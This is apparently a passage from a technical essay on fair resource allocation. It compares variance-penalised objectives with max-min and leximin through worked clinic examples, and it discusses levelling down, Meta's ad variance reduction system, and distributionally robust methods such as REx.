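In the extreme case, a variance penalty can favour giving nobody anything. Ogryczak's *Bicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation* compares benefits of (0, 0) and (2, 8). Every measure of spread is zero for (0, 0) and positive for (2, 8), so a planner who wants a high average and a low spread cannot rule out (0, 0). With variance as the measure, (2, 8) has an average of 5 and a variance of 9, so (0, 0) scores higher for any penalty weight λ above 5/9. An algorithm that learns by trial and error can get stuck at such an allocation.

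### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many methods for making algorithms fair level down, leaving better-off groups worse off without helping anyone else. They mainly criticise methods that require some rate, such as the share of cancers a screening model detects, to be equal across groups. A model can meet this requirement by raising the rate for the group that does worse, lowering it for the group that does better, or both. They object only to losses that don't contribute to anyone else's gain. A's loss of 120 points at the clinic is of this kind.

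In medicine the loss is a harm, since a screening model made worse for one group misses cancers it would otherwise have found. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that inflicting such a loss shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity and can add to stigma. Inflicting such a loss also fails the purpose of equality law and fairness research, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged groups. Few theories of justice support it. Prioritarians give extra weight to gains for the worse-off and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, but the loss neither benefits the worse-off nor brings anyone closer to having enough.

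*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) gives an example in which ten people each need five units of food to survive, but only forty units are available. Everyone dies if the food is shared equally, at four units each, while unequal shares can save eight people. If each person counts as a separate group and survival counts as 1, saving eight gives an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. For any λ above 5, the variance-penalised objective scores letting all ten die higher than saving eight.

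Levelling down also happens in practice. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness make some subgroups much worse off. The best field evidence concerns online advertising. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to make the audience that sees a housing advert more like the audience eligible to see it, by gender and estimated race. Meta's Variance Reduction System does this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids for different users.

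The system's "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the views, so it is a different quantity from the between-group variance. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience and women get 60 per cent of the views, the system's "variance" is 10 per cent. Because this measure depends only on shares, it stays the same if every group sees the advert half as often.

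*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 36 pairs of identical adverts, with the system switched on for one advert in each pair. Each advert ran for a day on a budget of $20. The system met its target. Racial variance was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without it and below 10 per cent in all 18 with it. But adverts with the system on reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. One advert was for a hair product, which the researchers expected Meta's algorithm to show mostly to Black women. In four of six pairs, both of the groups they compared saw less of this advert when the system was on.

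The two adverts in a pair ran on separate audiences, so differences in competition from other advertisers may explain part of the result. Still, a second experiment suggests the loss was avoidable. Imana and colleagues divided the $20 equally between four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, each group saw more of the advert than under Meta's system. The researchers recommend adding a rule that total views must not fall. The equivalent rule at the clinic would forbid leaving a slot empty when someone could use it.

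### Defences of levelling down

Some egalitarians accept that levelling down can be an improvement in one respect. According to Hertweck and colleagues, the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin argue that justice, before any compromise with other values, is best described as equality in conditions people did not choose, even when this requires levelling down. On this view, (120, 20) can be more just than (240, 20) and still be the worse choice overall.

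The variance-penalised objective also combines equality with average benefit, so the dispute is about the exchange rate between them. Moving from (240, 20) to (120, 20) lowers average benefit by 60 points. At λ = 0.01, the fall in variance counts for 96 points. Someone who defends the move has to defend that rate, which requires a much stronger claim than that equality has some value.

The defence is more convincing when one group's advantage harms the other. If the resource were interview coaching and both groups competed for the same jobs, leaving A's places empty would help B. But a planner who measured benefit properly would then count B's gain against A's loss. At the clinic, better health for A does not harm B.

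A second defence is that many decisions share out a fixed number of places. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), which Mittelstadt and Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a university that has filled every place and can admit more students from one group only by admitting fewer from another. The paper argues that under a fixed budget, giving the advantaged group less is often necessary, and that levelling down means deliberately leaving resources unused. By this test, moving the clinic from (300, 0) to (150, 50) is a legitimate transfer because every slot that A loses goes to B, but the 40 empty slots in the ceiling example are levelling down.

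Goethals and colleagues also prove that, under a fixed budget, minimising the largest harm to any group equalises harm across groups. If some of the budget were unspent, or one group were better off than the others, the planner could reduce the largest harm by spending the remainder on the worst-off groups or moving places to them from the better-off group. The best allocation therefore uses the whole budget and leaves all groups equal. The proof depends on every extra place reducing harm in the group that gets it. A ceiling breaks this condition, which is why the best achievable result for B at the clinic leaves A far ahead.

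However, transferring slots can be almost as wasteful as leaving them empty. Suppose that slots beyond the twentieth give B 0.01 points each instead of nothing. With λ = 0.01, the planner gives B the 40 slots that were empty before, and the benefits are about (120, 20.4). No slot goes unused, so the allocation passes the test that Goethals and colleagues propose. But compared with (240, 20), A still loses about 120 points and B gains 0.4. Anyone who objected to the empty slots should object to this allocation for nearly the same reasons.

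### Choosing λ

The threshold 1/(2λ) is easier to discuss than λ because it is measured in points. A planner who sets λ = 0.005 places no value on more benefit for a group that is already 100 points above the average.

The variance penalty also justifies a larger loss of average benefit when the gap being narrowed is wider. At λ = 0.005, narrowing the gap between two equally weighted groups from 100 points to 90 justifies losing up to about 2.4 points of average benefit, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 justifies losing less than 0.4.

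The right λ depends on the budget as well as on the unit of measurement. With S slots instead of 100, the formula for A's slots at the clinic becomes

$$x = \frac{S}{4} + \frac{1}{8\lambda}$$

up to a maximum of S. The second term doesn't depend on the budget. The table shows the result at λ = 0.005.

| Budget | Slots for A | A's share of the slots | Benefits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.5 | 75% | (112.5, 12.5) |
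| 100 | 50 | 50% | (150, 50) |
| 200 | 75 | 37.5% | (225, 125) |
| 400 | 125 | 31% | (375, 275) |

Doubling the budget from 100 slots to 200 cuts A's share of the slots from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent, even though the objective and the way the groups respond stay the same. The planner allows A the same 100-point lead at every budget, and that lead shrinks relative to the benefits as they grow. Max-min gives A 25 per cent of the slots whatever the budget.

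Budget cuts fall mainly on the group that is already behind. If the clinic drops from 100 slots to 50 and the planner keeps λ at 0.005, A loses a quarter of its benefit and B loses three quarters. Doubling λ to 0.01 would keep the slots evenly divided. A planner who leaves λ alone while the budget changes has chosen, perhaps without noticing, to allow a fixed lead in points between the groups rather than a fixed ratio. Which of the two is fair is a choice about values.

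A planner can avoid retuning the weight by using a penalty that scales in proportion to benefit. The standard deviation and the variance divided by average benefit are both in points, so the weight on either one has no unit. The groups' shares of the slots then stay the same when the unit changes or when the budget and all the benefits grow in proportion.

The planner can also choose λ so that no group's weight can become negative. To do this, the planner finds the largest distance above the average that any group could reach and keeps λ at or below one over twice that distance. At the clinic, A can be at most 150 points above the average, when it has all 100 slots, so λ can be at most 1/300. With B's ceiling in place, λ = 1/300 gives (240, 20) and leaves no slot empty. However, the limit on λ weakens the penalty. Without the ceiling, λ = 1/300 gives (187.5, 37.5), and the planner cannot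 get closer to equality without exceeding the limit. If the budget grows, the limit has to fall.

### Penalising only shortfalls

The variance penalises groups above the average as well as groups below it. Penalising only squared shortfalls below the average still discourages gains to A, because they raise the average and so increase B's shortfall even though B has lost nothing. In the ceiling example with λ = 0.01, a penalty on squared shortfalls lets A reach 220 points instead of 120, but the planner still leaves almost seven slots empty.

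Ogryczak found conditions under which a penalty is safe. The penalty should be proportional to scale, so that doubling every benefit doubles the penalty, and the penalty for a mixture of two benefit vectors should never exceed the same mixture of their separate penalties. Most importantly, the penalty, including its weight, must never exceed the largest shortfall below the average. The average minus the largest shortfall is the lowest benefit, so under this limit the score never falls below the lowest benefit.

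The condition works because the gains can be scored as a benefit vector. None of them is negative, so their lowest value is at least zero, and so is their score. By the first two properties, the score of the old benefits plus the gains is at least the sum of their separate scores, so adding the gains cannot lower the score.

The condition also ensures that moving a little benefit from a better-off group to a worse-off one never lowers the score. *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation* (Ogryczak, 2005) compares (0.01, 1) with (0.02, 0.99), which has the same total but is slightly more equal. Any penalty that meets the condition ranks the second at least as high as the first.

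For m groups that count equally, Ogryczak derives the largest weight that keeps each penalty within the limit.

| Penalty | Largest safe weight |
|---|---|
| Largest shortfall below the average | 1 |
| Square root of the average squared shortfall | 1 |
| Average absolute distance from the average | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | $1/\sqrt{m-1}$ |
| Largest gap between any two groups | $1/m$ |
| Variance, or average squared shortfall | none |

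The objective is max-min when the largest shortfall has a weight of 1. The safe weight for the standard deviation falls as the number of groups grows, from 1 with two groups to 0.5 with five and a third with ten. The variance has a safe weight λ only if benefits have a known maximum, as at the clinic. Doubling every benefit quadruples the variance but only doubles the largest shortfall, so without a maximum, the penalty exceeds the limit for any λ once benefits are large enough.

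In the ceiling example, a planner who subtracts 0.8 times the standard deviation from the mean chooses (240, 20). With two equally weighted groups, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so each extra point for A adds 0.1 to the score, however far ahead A is.

### Putting efficiency first

A planner can also use the variance only to choose among the options with the best average. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for prediction models whose training data did not record anyone's group. Its method, VFair, looks for the models with the lowest average error and picks the one whose errors vary least from person to person. The idea is that if everyone's error is similar, the average errors of any two groups will be similar too.

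During training, VFair weights each person by how far their error is above or below the average, much as the marginal-weight formula does for groups. People with unusually low errors could therefore get negative weights, and training would then adjust the model to increase their errors. Wang and colleagues prevent this by increasing the emphasis on average error until no weight is negative.

VFair worked best when models predicted a quantity. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the largest gap in error between groups fell from 0.025 to 0.009, while average error rose only slightly, from 0.2308 to 0.2315. VFair gained little when the researchers counted predictions as right or wrong, since spreading errors more evenly often doesn't change the counts.

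The method needs many nearly equivalent solutions to choose from, which large models often have. In the clinic example, only (300, 0) has the highest average, so the method has no alternatives. The planner could accept a lower average to allow more allocations, but that brings back the original problem. In the ceiling example, (120, 20) has the smallest variance among allocations with an average of at least 70, and it again leaves 40 slots empty.

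Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, start from the Pareto frontier instead. Their planner uses data from an experiment to decide who should get a treatment or a place on a programme. The planner discards every policy that is not on the frontier, then picks the fairest of the rest. The medical principle of first doing no harm motivates this approach. If unfairness is the gap between the groups' benefits, treating nobody has zero unfairness, but the planner discards that policy because it wastes capacity.

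Viviano and Bradic find the frontier using the fact that every policy on it maximises a weighted average of the two groups' benefits for some pair of weights. They compute the highest weighted average for many pairs of weights, then search for the least unfair policy that reaches the maximum for at least one pair. The planner has to define unfairness but doesn't have to choose λ or the group weights. Viviano and Bradic prove that the result is never less fair than a policy that maximises a weighted average with weights fixed in advance. When the planner estimates benefits from a sample, estimation error adds unfairness that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, for the measures of unfairness they analyse.

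With B's ceiling at 20 points, the frontier runs from (300, 0) to (240, 20), and the smallest gap is at (240, 20), the leximin allocation. Choosing the smallest gap on the frontier avoids empty slots, but it gives fairness absolute priority among the allocations that remain. If extra slots give B 0.01 points each, the frontier extends to equality at about (20.7, 20.7), which both this method and leximin select. Compared with (240, 20), A loses 219 points and B gains 0.7. The variance penalty with λ = 0.01 is milder here, giving about (120, 20.4), because its objective still includes the average.

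When the options are indivisible, choosing the point on the frontier with the smallest gap can leave the lowest group worse off than max-min would. Suppose the only choices are (10, 4) and (5, 20). Neither is better for both groups, and the gap is smaller in (10, 4), so the method picks it and the lowest group gets 4 points. Max-min picks (5, 20), where the lowest group gets 5.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a simpler alternative, which they call levelling up, in which every group must reach a minimum level and the planner then optimises as usual. At the clinic without a ceiling, suppose the planner requires at least 50 points for each group and then maximises the average. This gives (150, 50), the same result as the variance penalty with λ = 0.005. With B's ceiling and a floor of 20 points, the result is (240, 20), whether further slots give B nothing or 0.01 points each. Goethals and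 colleagues suggest that the people responsible could agree on a floor, as they already do for the detection rate in cancer screening. They would need to know what each group can gain, however, because a floor can be impossible to meet. With the ceiling, B cannot reach 30 points even with all 100 slots.

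## When the two objectives choose the same allocation

At the clinic, the variance-penalised objective gives a different allocation from max-min at every finite λ. Penalising the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, can give the same allocation as max-min. With two equally weighted groups, the average benefit minus the standard deviation equals the benefit to the worse-off group, so max-min is equivalent to maximising the average with a penalty for inequality.

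### Two groups of equal weight

With two groups of equal weight, the average lies halfway between their benefits and the standard deviation is half the gap. Subtracting it from the average leaves the lower benefit:

$$\frac{b_{\text{high}} + b_{\text{low}}}{2} - \frac{b_{\text{high}} - b_{\text{low}}}{2} = b_{\text{low}}$$

For the benefit vector (150, 50), the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 50, so the average minus the standard deviation is 50, which is also the smaller benefit. The two quantities are equal for every allocation between two groups, so a planner who maximises one also maximises the other.

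The planner could also multiply the standard deviation by some other weight κ (kappa). When group A has x slots and x is at least 25, the average at the clinic is 50 + x and the standard deviation is 2x − 50, so the score is

$$50 + x - \kappa(2x - 50)$$

Each extra slot for A changes this score by 1 − 2κ. If κ is above 1/2, extra slots for A lower the score and the planner stops at (75, 75), the max-min allocation. If κ is below 1/2, A gets all 100 slots and the result is (300, 0). At exactly 1/2, every split that gives A between 25 and 100 slots scores 75. Raising κ from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the clinic from (300, 0) to (75, 75), and raising it further to 1 does not change the allocation.

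The variance penalty closes the gap gradually and never completely.

| λ | Benefits (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | (150, 50) | 100 |
| 0.05 | (82.5, 72.5) | 10 |
| 0.5 | (75.75, 74.75) | 1 |
| 5 | (75.075, 74.975) | 0.1 |

The difference arises because, under the variance penalty, each point of gap removed reduces the penalty by less as the groups approach equality, while the loss in average benefit per point stays the same. The standard deviation, by contrast, falls by half a point for each point of gap removed, whether the gap is 100 points or 1.

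Wang and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained prediction models on four benchmark datasets. Penalising the variance of people's errors gave a lower variance than penalising the standard deviation, but larger disparities between groups. They penalised the spread between individuals, so the result is only indirect evidence about penalties on group averages.

The identity also holds for measures of inequality other than the standard deviation. Tsang and Shehadeh prove that with two groups, every convex fairness measure is a constant times the gap between the groups' benefits. Subtracting any such measure from the average, with the right weight, therefore gives max-min. A convex fairness measure is continuous, is zero only when all groups benefit equally, and does not change when groups swap benefits or all gain the same amount. It doubles when every benefit doubles, and its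 value for a weighted average of two benefit vectors is at most the same weighted average of its values for those vectors. Variance is not a convex fairness measure because it quadruples when every benefit doubles.

For the two objectives to match, the groups have to count equally in the average. Suppose a minority holds 10 per cent of the population and the planner uses population weights. If the majority gains 100 points and the minority 20, the average is 92 and the standard deviation is 24, so the planner has to subtract three standard deviations from the average to reach the lower benefit. If the minority gains 100 and the majority 20, the average is 28 and the standard deviation is still 24, so the planner has to subtract only one third of a standard deviation, and no single κ works in both cases.

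### When max-min equalises every group

The two objectives can also agree when there are more than two groups. If the max-min allocation gives every group the same benefit, t, and no other allocation gives any group more without giving another less, then the variance-penalised allocation approaches the max-min allocation as λ grows.

The equal allocation has no variance, so it scores t. Any allocation that the planner prefers must score at least as much, which means that

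$$\text{variance} \le \frac{\text{average benefit} - t}{\lambda}$$

Average benefit is limited by what the resource can produce, so as λ grows the variance shrinks towards zero and the groups' benefits converge on a common level. That level is t, the max-min floor, because no allocation gives every group more than t and the average is always at least t.

Bachmat and Livni Navon give conditions under which max-min gives every group the same benefit in their appointments problem, where a group's benefit is the number of true cases found per member. Every group must be able to gain from more appointments, meaning that some of its members with the condition would remain unseen even if the planner had twice the budget, whomever the planner chose to see. The planner must also be able to adjust the chance of an appointment separately in each group, and the budget must cover less than half of the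 population.

Under these conditions, if one group benefits more than the worst-off groups, a planner can take a few of its appointments and share them among those groups. Each of them gains, so the lowest benefit rises, and the original allocation was not the max-min one.

These conditions are hard to meet. B's ceiling at the clinic violates the requirement that every group can gain more. That requirement also excludes small groups, because each group must be larger than twice the budget. If a city has appointments for 1 per cent of its residents, a minority of 1.5 per cent is too small for the guarantee to apply, although max-min may still equalise the groups.

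Adjusting each group's chances separately can also be illegal. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that using protected characteristics as inputs to predictions is illegal in areas such as credit and insurance. A lender who cannot treat two groups differently may be unable to move loans from one to the other without also changing who gets them within each group.

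Bachmat and Livni Navon also connect max-min with equal opportunity, a common fairness rule in machine learning, which here requires the planner to reach the same share of people with the condition in each group. A group's benefit is the share of its members who have the condition multiplied by the share of those with the condition whom the planner reaches. If the condition is equally common in every group, benefits are therefore equal exactly when equal opportunity holds, and max-min gives the same allocation as maximising the number of cases found under equal opportunity.

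When the condition is more common in one group, equal opportunity gives that group more appointments. Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, with 200 cases in the first and 100 in the second. There are 60 appointments, and each has a 50% chance of finding a case, whichever group it goes to.

| Rule | Appointments | Cases found | Share of cases reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min on cases per member | 30 and 30 | 15 and 15 | 7.5% and 15% |
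| Equal opportunity | 40 and 20 | 20 and 10 | 10% and 10% |

If the planner measured benefit as the share of cases reached, max-min and a variance penalty with unlimited λ would both give the equal-opportunity allocation. The two objectives agree in this limit on either scale, but what they equalise depends on the scale.

### When equality requires waste

Max-min cannot always equalise the groups without wasting slots. When B can gain at most 20 points, leximin produces (240, 20). As λ increases without limit, the variance-penalised allocation approaches (20, 20), which leaves 73 slots empty.

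Diana and colleagues describe the same situation for prediction models. They minimise the highest error rate in any group, which is max-min with errors in place of benefits, and compare the result with a model that has the same error rate in every group. If that shared rate is 15 per cent, no group has an error rate above 15 per cent under the model that minimises the highest rate, because otherwise the equal model would have a lower maximum. Equalising errors therefore never gives any group a lower error rate than minimising the highest one does, and may give some groups a higher rate.

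This means a designer can find the best equal-error model by first minimising the highest error, then deliberately making predictions worse for every group whose error is lower. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) proves a similar result and recommends this order even to designers who require exact equality, since the outcome is at least as good as that of searching for an equal-error model directly.

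Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families may be disadvantaged, so a designer who raises the error rate for one group without lowering it for another can't claim to be redistributing from rich to poor. The same reasoning underlies the levelling-down objection. The preprint version, *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), also reports experiments in which minimising the highest error gave an overall error no worse than equalising errors did, and left some groups markedly better off.

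With two groups, max-min still comes as close to equality as it can without waste. Han and colleagues note that when no point on the Pareto frontier gives the groups equal errors, minimising the highest error selects the frontier point closest to equality. At the clinic with the ceiling, that point is (240, 20). With three groups, max-min can choose the less equal of two allocations even when neither wastes anything.

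### A disagreement with three groups

Suppose a planner has to choose between two allocations for three groups of equal size.

| Benefits | Lowest | Average | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 60, 120) | 60 | 80 | 800 | 28.3 |
| (50, 80, 80) | 50 | 70 | 200 | 14.1 |

Max-min selects (60, 60, 120) over (50, 80, 80) because its lowest benefit is higher. Its average is also higher. The variance-penalised scores are 80 − 800λ for (60, 60, 120) and 70 − 200λ for (50, 80, 80), so the variance-penalised objective selects (50, 80, 80) once λ exceeds 1/60.

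Compared with (60, 60, 120), the allocation (50, 80, 80) gives the lowest group 10 points less, the middle group 20 more and the highest group 40 less. Two thirds of the variance in (60, 60, 120) comes from the group at 120. Bringing that group closer to the others lowers the variance enough to outweigh the fall in the average from 80 to 70.

The two objectives can disagree even when the planner can choose any mixture of the two options. Max-min still selects (60, 60, 120), but the variance-penalised objective selects a different allocation once λ exceeds 1/120. At λ = 1/60 it selects the midpoint, (55, 70, 100), and as λ grows further its choice approaches (50, 80, 80).

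A standard-deviation penalty doesn't restore the agreement either. Max-min chooses (60, 60, 120) over (50, 80, 80), but with κ = 1, the weight that reproduces max-min for two groups, (60, 60, 120) scores 51.7 and (50, 80, 80) scores 55.9. The planner chooses (50, 80, 80) whenever κ is above 0.71.

### Worst cases over group weights

The agreement for two groups and the disagreement for three have the same explanation, which starts from the game behind max-min. In this game, an adversary chooses the group weights to make the weighted average of the groups' benefits as low as possible. If the adversary may choose any non-negative weights that add up to 1, it puts all the weight on the group with the lowest benefit, so a planner who prepares for this adversary follows max-min.

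Now suppose the adversary has to stay close to equal weights. For m groups, the chi-square distance of the weights $q_g$ from equal weights is

$$D(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_g (m q_g - 1)^2$$

All the weights with D(q) no greater than some radius ρ (rho) form a ball around the equal weights. A weighted average can be split into the ordinary average and a correction:

$$\sum_g q_g b_g = \bar b + \frac{1}{m}\sum_g (m q_g - 1)(b_g - \bar b)$$

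By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the correction is never lower than −√ρ times the standard deviation σ. The adversary reaches that limit by moving weight from groups above the average to groups below it, in proportion to their distance from the average:

$$q_g = \frac{1}{m}\left(1 - \sqrt{\rho}\ \frac{b_g - \bar b}{\sigma}\right)$$

The worst case is therefore $\bar b - \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$, the average benefit minus a standard-deviation penalty with κ = √ρ. This holds as long as no weight is negative. The group with the highest benefit is the first to get a negative weight, which happens when its benefit is more than σ/√ρ above the average.

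With two groups, the non-negative weights form a line segment, running from all the weight on one group to all the weight on the other. The ball is a segment with the same centre, and the two coincide at ρ = 1, so the standard-deviation penalty with κ = 1 is identical to max-min. With three groups, the non-negative weights form a triangle and the ball is a disc. The disc touches the sides of the triangle when κ = 0.71 and reaches its corners only when κ = 1.41. Between these values, the disc includes some negative weights and excludes some weights that max-min allows.

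| Groups | Largest κ with no negative weights, whatever the benefits | Smallest κ at which the ball covers all non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 3 |

The middle column is 1/√(m − 1), which Ogryczak derived as the largest safe weight on the standard deviation. At or below this weight, a gain for one group cannot lower the score.

Negative weights cause the disagreement between the standard-deviation penalty and max-min in the three-group example. At κ = 1, the weights for (60, 60, 120) are 0.57, 0.57 and −0.14, so each extra point for the group at 120 lowers the allocation's score. If the adversary keeps the same radius but may not use negative weights, (60, 60, 120) scores 60 and (50, 80, 80) still scores 55.9. With this restriction, (50, 80, 80) does not score higher than (60, 60, 120) at any radius.

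The same account explains why the clinic switches to equality at κ = 1/2. To hold the planner at (75, 75), the adversary needs weights under which moving a slot between groups leaves the weighted total unchanged. A slot is worth 3 points to A and 1 to B, so the weights must be 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B. Their chi-square distance from equal weights is 1/4, and its square root is the threshold, κ = 1/2.

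If the clinic also serves group C, which gains 2 points per slot, and no group has a ceiling, max-min gives each group about 54.5 points. The weights that support this allocation are 2/11 for A, 6/11 for B and 3/11 for C, and any κ above 0.46 produces it exactly. Whenever max-min equalises the groups and the planner can mix allocations, any κ above √(m − 1) is enough, because the ball then contains every set of non-negative weights.

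The variance penalty corresponds to an adversary who pays a fee instead of facing a limit:

$$\bar b - \lambda\sigma^2 = \min_q\ \Big[\sum_g q_g b_g + \frac{D(q)}{4\lambda}\Big]$$

Here the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. For the allocation (150, 50) and λ = 0.005, the adversary chooses weights of 1/4 and 3/4. The weighted average is 75 and the penalty for unequal weights is 12.5, so the total is 87.5, the same score as the original formula gives.

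As λ grows, the penalty on the adversary's choice of weights disappears. If the adversary can use negative weights, it can then lower the score without limit whenever two groups' benefits differ, so the planner has to make all benefits equal. If the adversary is restricted to non-negative weights, it can only lower the score to the lowest benefit, so the planner chooses the max-min allocation. The two limits give the same allocation when max-min makes all benefits equal.

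### From samples to training environments

Statisticians derived the chi-square result because a sample average can look good by chance. They calculated how bad the average could be if the true frequencies differed slightly from those in the sample. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) shows that this worst-case loss is close to the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and gives conditions under which the two are equal. The worst-case version is often easier to minimise because it is convex whenever the loss itself is convex, while the variance-penalised version may not be.

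*Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) gives the version for benefits, which is the average minus a scaled standard deviation. This version requires the sample variance to be large enough compared with the squared distance between the highest value and the average, the same condition that keeps the highest group's weight from going negative. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), most other ways of measuring distance between weights often lead to a variance penalty too, provided the ball of allowed weights is small.

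*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) applies the idea to groups of data. It studies models that learn from several environments and then have to work in a new one. In its method, MM-REx, the adversary's weights add up to 1 and none may fall below some limit, which can be negative. If the limit is −a, the planner's score, translated from errors into benefits, is

$$b_{\text{lowest}} - m\,a\,(\bar b - b_{\text{lowest}})$$

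With a = 0, MM-REx is the same as max-min. With two groups, it equals the average minus (1 + 2a) standard deviations, so the two-group identity extends to larger penalties. The identity no longer holds with three groups, because MM-REx gives the same weight to every group except the worst-off. In the earlier example, the average is 20 points above the lowest benefit in both allocations, so MM-REx scores (60, 60, 120) 10 points higher than the other allocation, however negative the weights become.

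The paper also proposes V-REx, which penalises the variance of the errors across environments. The researchers found it simpler and more stable than MM-REx, and proved that both methods force the errors to be equal in the limit. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) replace the variance with the standard deviation. They show that this penalty equals the worst case over a chi-square region when the weights are allowed to be negative enough, and that it is equivalent to MM-REx when there are two environments.

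Xie and colleagues also suggest a way to choose κ by treating the training environments as a random sample of all possible ones. For 97.5 per cent confidence, they divide 1.96 by the square root of the number of environments, which gives a κ of 1.13 for three environments. This is above 0.71, the threshold beyond which the best environment can receive a negative weight.

Negative weights can be useful when the goal is to do well in an unseen environment. The REx paper tests this with a model that sorts images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Colour indicated the right answer 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment. The digit's shape was a reliable guide in all three.

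| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Max-min across training environments | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Variance penalty (V-REx) | 71.5% | 68.7% |

The researchers tuned some of these methods on the test data, so the exact figures may be optimistic, but the difference is very large. The max-min model relied on colour because colour helped in both training environments. The variance penalty removed the difference between those environments, which lowered training accuracy by 17 points and led the model to rely on shape.

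This result gives little support to using a variance penalty for allocation. The penalty made results worse in the training environments and better in an environment outside the training data. At a clinic, the groups that lose are the people the planner is supposed to help. The REx researchers make a similar distinction, noting that equality between groups is the goal in fairness research but only a method in theirs. They also report that REx performs poorly when some environments are inherently noisier than others, because it can make predictions equally bad everywhere. Inherent noise has the same effect as B's ceiling at the clinic.

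On more ordinary image collections, the choice between a penalty and max-min made little difference. Xie and colleagues trained models on three types of image and recorded the lowest accuracy across four types. In eight tests, a standard-deviation penalty with κ = 1.13 and max-min differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, which is within the usual variation between repeated runs. Xie and colleagues used the best accuracy reached at any point during training, so the figures overstate the accuracy of both methods.

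### Other limits on the weights

The chi-square ball is one of many sets of weights that a planner could guard against. Tsang and Shehadeh prove that every convex fairness measure is a worst case over some set of lists of weights, where each list adds up to zero and its weights are assigned to the groups in order of benefit. For the range, the set contains a single list, with −1 for the lowest group, 1 for the highest and 0 for the rest. For the standard deviation, it contains infinitely many lists. A planner who cannot settle on one list can start from a set of plausible ones and derive the measure from it.

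Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, use only non-negative weights. They use coherent risk measures, a tool from finance, which must never fall when losses rise. Negative weights would break this rule by rewarding changes that make a better-off group worse off. One of their measures takes the average loss and adds a penalty for groups with above-average losses, with a weight of at most 1 on the penalty. The equivalent for benefits is a penalty for groups with below-average benefits. Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, apply measures of this kind to disaster relief. A central authority divides supplies between areas, and each area manages its own response and evaluates its own risk without having to share confidential data.

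Excluding negative weights does not guarantee agreement with max-min. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) covers a measure called conditional value at risk, under which no group's weight may exceed its normal share divided by a number α. With three equal groups and α = 2/3, the cap is one half, so the adversary puts half of the weight on each of the two lowest groups. On this measure (60, 60, 120) scores 60 and (50, 80, 80) scores 65, so the planner chooses (50, 80, 80). The reason differs from the one under the variance penalty, because here the group at 120 has no weight. The planner accepts a loss of 10 points for the lowest group because the next group gains 20. Lowering α to 1/3 raises the cap to 1, which makes the objective the same as max-min.

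## Why an average-benefit term can raise every group

In the variance-penalised objective, the average term protects the worse-off as well as serving efficiency. Because of this term, an equal gain for every group improves the objective, and when the variance is low, a high average guarantees each group a minimum benefit. Maximising the average with no penalty can also raise every group's benefit, but only for some kinds of resource.

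### Equal and low, or equal and high

Suppose the clinic's planner minimises the variance and ignores the average. Giving 3⅓ slots to group A and 10 to group B produces benefits of (10, 10) and leaves almost 87 slots empty. Using all 100 slots produces (75, 75). Both allocations have zero variance, as does closing the clinic, so the planner has no reason to prefer any of the three. With the average in the objective, (75, 75) scores 75 and (10, 10) scores 10 at any λ. The groups' marginal weights add up to 1 when the objective includes the average and to zero when it doesn't, so without the average, raising every group's benefit by one point would not change the objective.

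Algorithms for influence maximisation can get stuck at an equal but low allocation. Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a few people (the seeds) to receive information first, so that it spreads as widely as possible through their contacts. *Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs* (Abhelakh, Mao and Wang, 2026) presents a method that adds seeds one at a time, weighing how many people each candidate would reach against how unevenly that reach would fall across communities. Before the first seed, every community is equal at zero because nobody has heard anything, so the fairness term favours the candidate who would reach the fewest people. The method therefore applies the term only from the second seed onwards. On seven real networks, it reached about as many people as the best methods that ignore fairness, with much smaller differences between communities.

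Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, find a similar problem in simulated games with three players, a principal and two agents. The principal offers the agents a share of whatever they produce and keeps the rest. The agents differ in skill, but the principal cannot see their skill levels and must offer both the same share. An agent who expects to lose money can refuse. If both refuse, all three players end up with nothing and are perfectly equal. Tłuczek and colleagues show that a principal who cares only about the variance of final wealth finds this outcome at least as good as any contract that gets work done.

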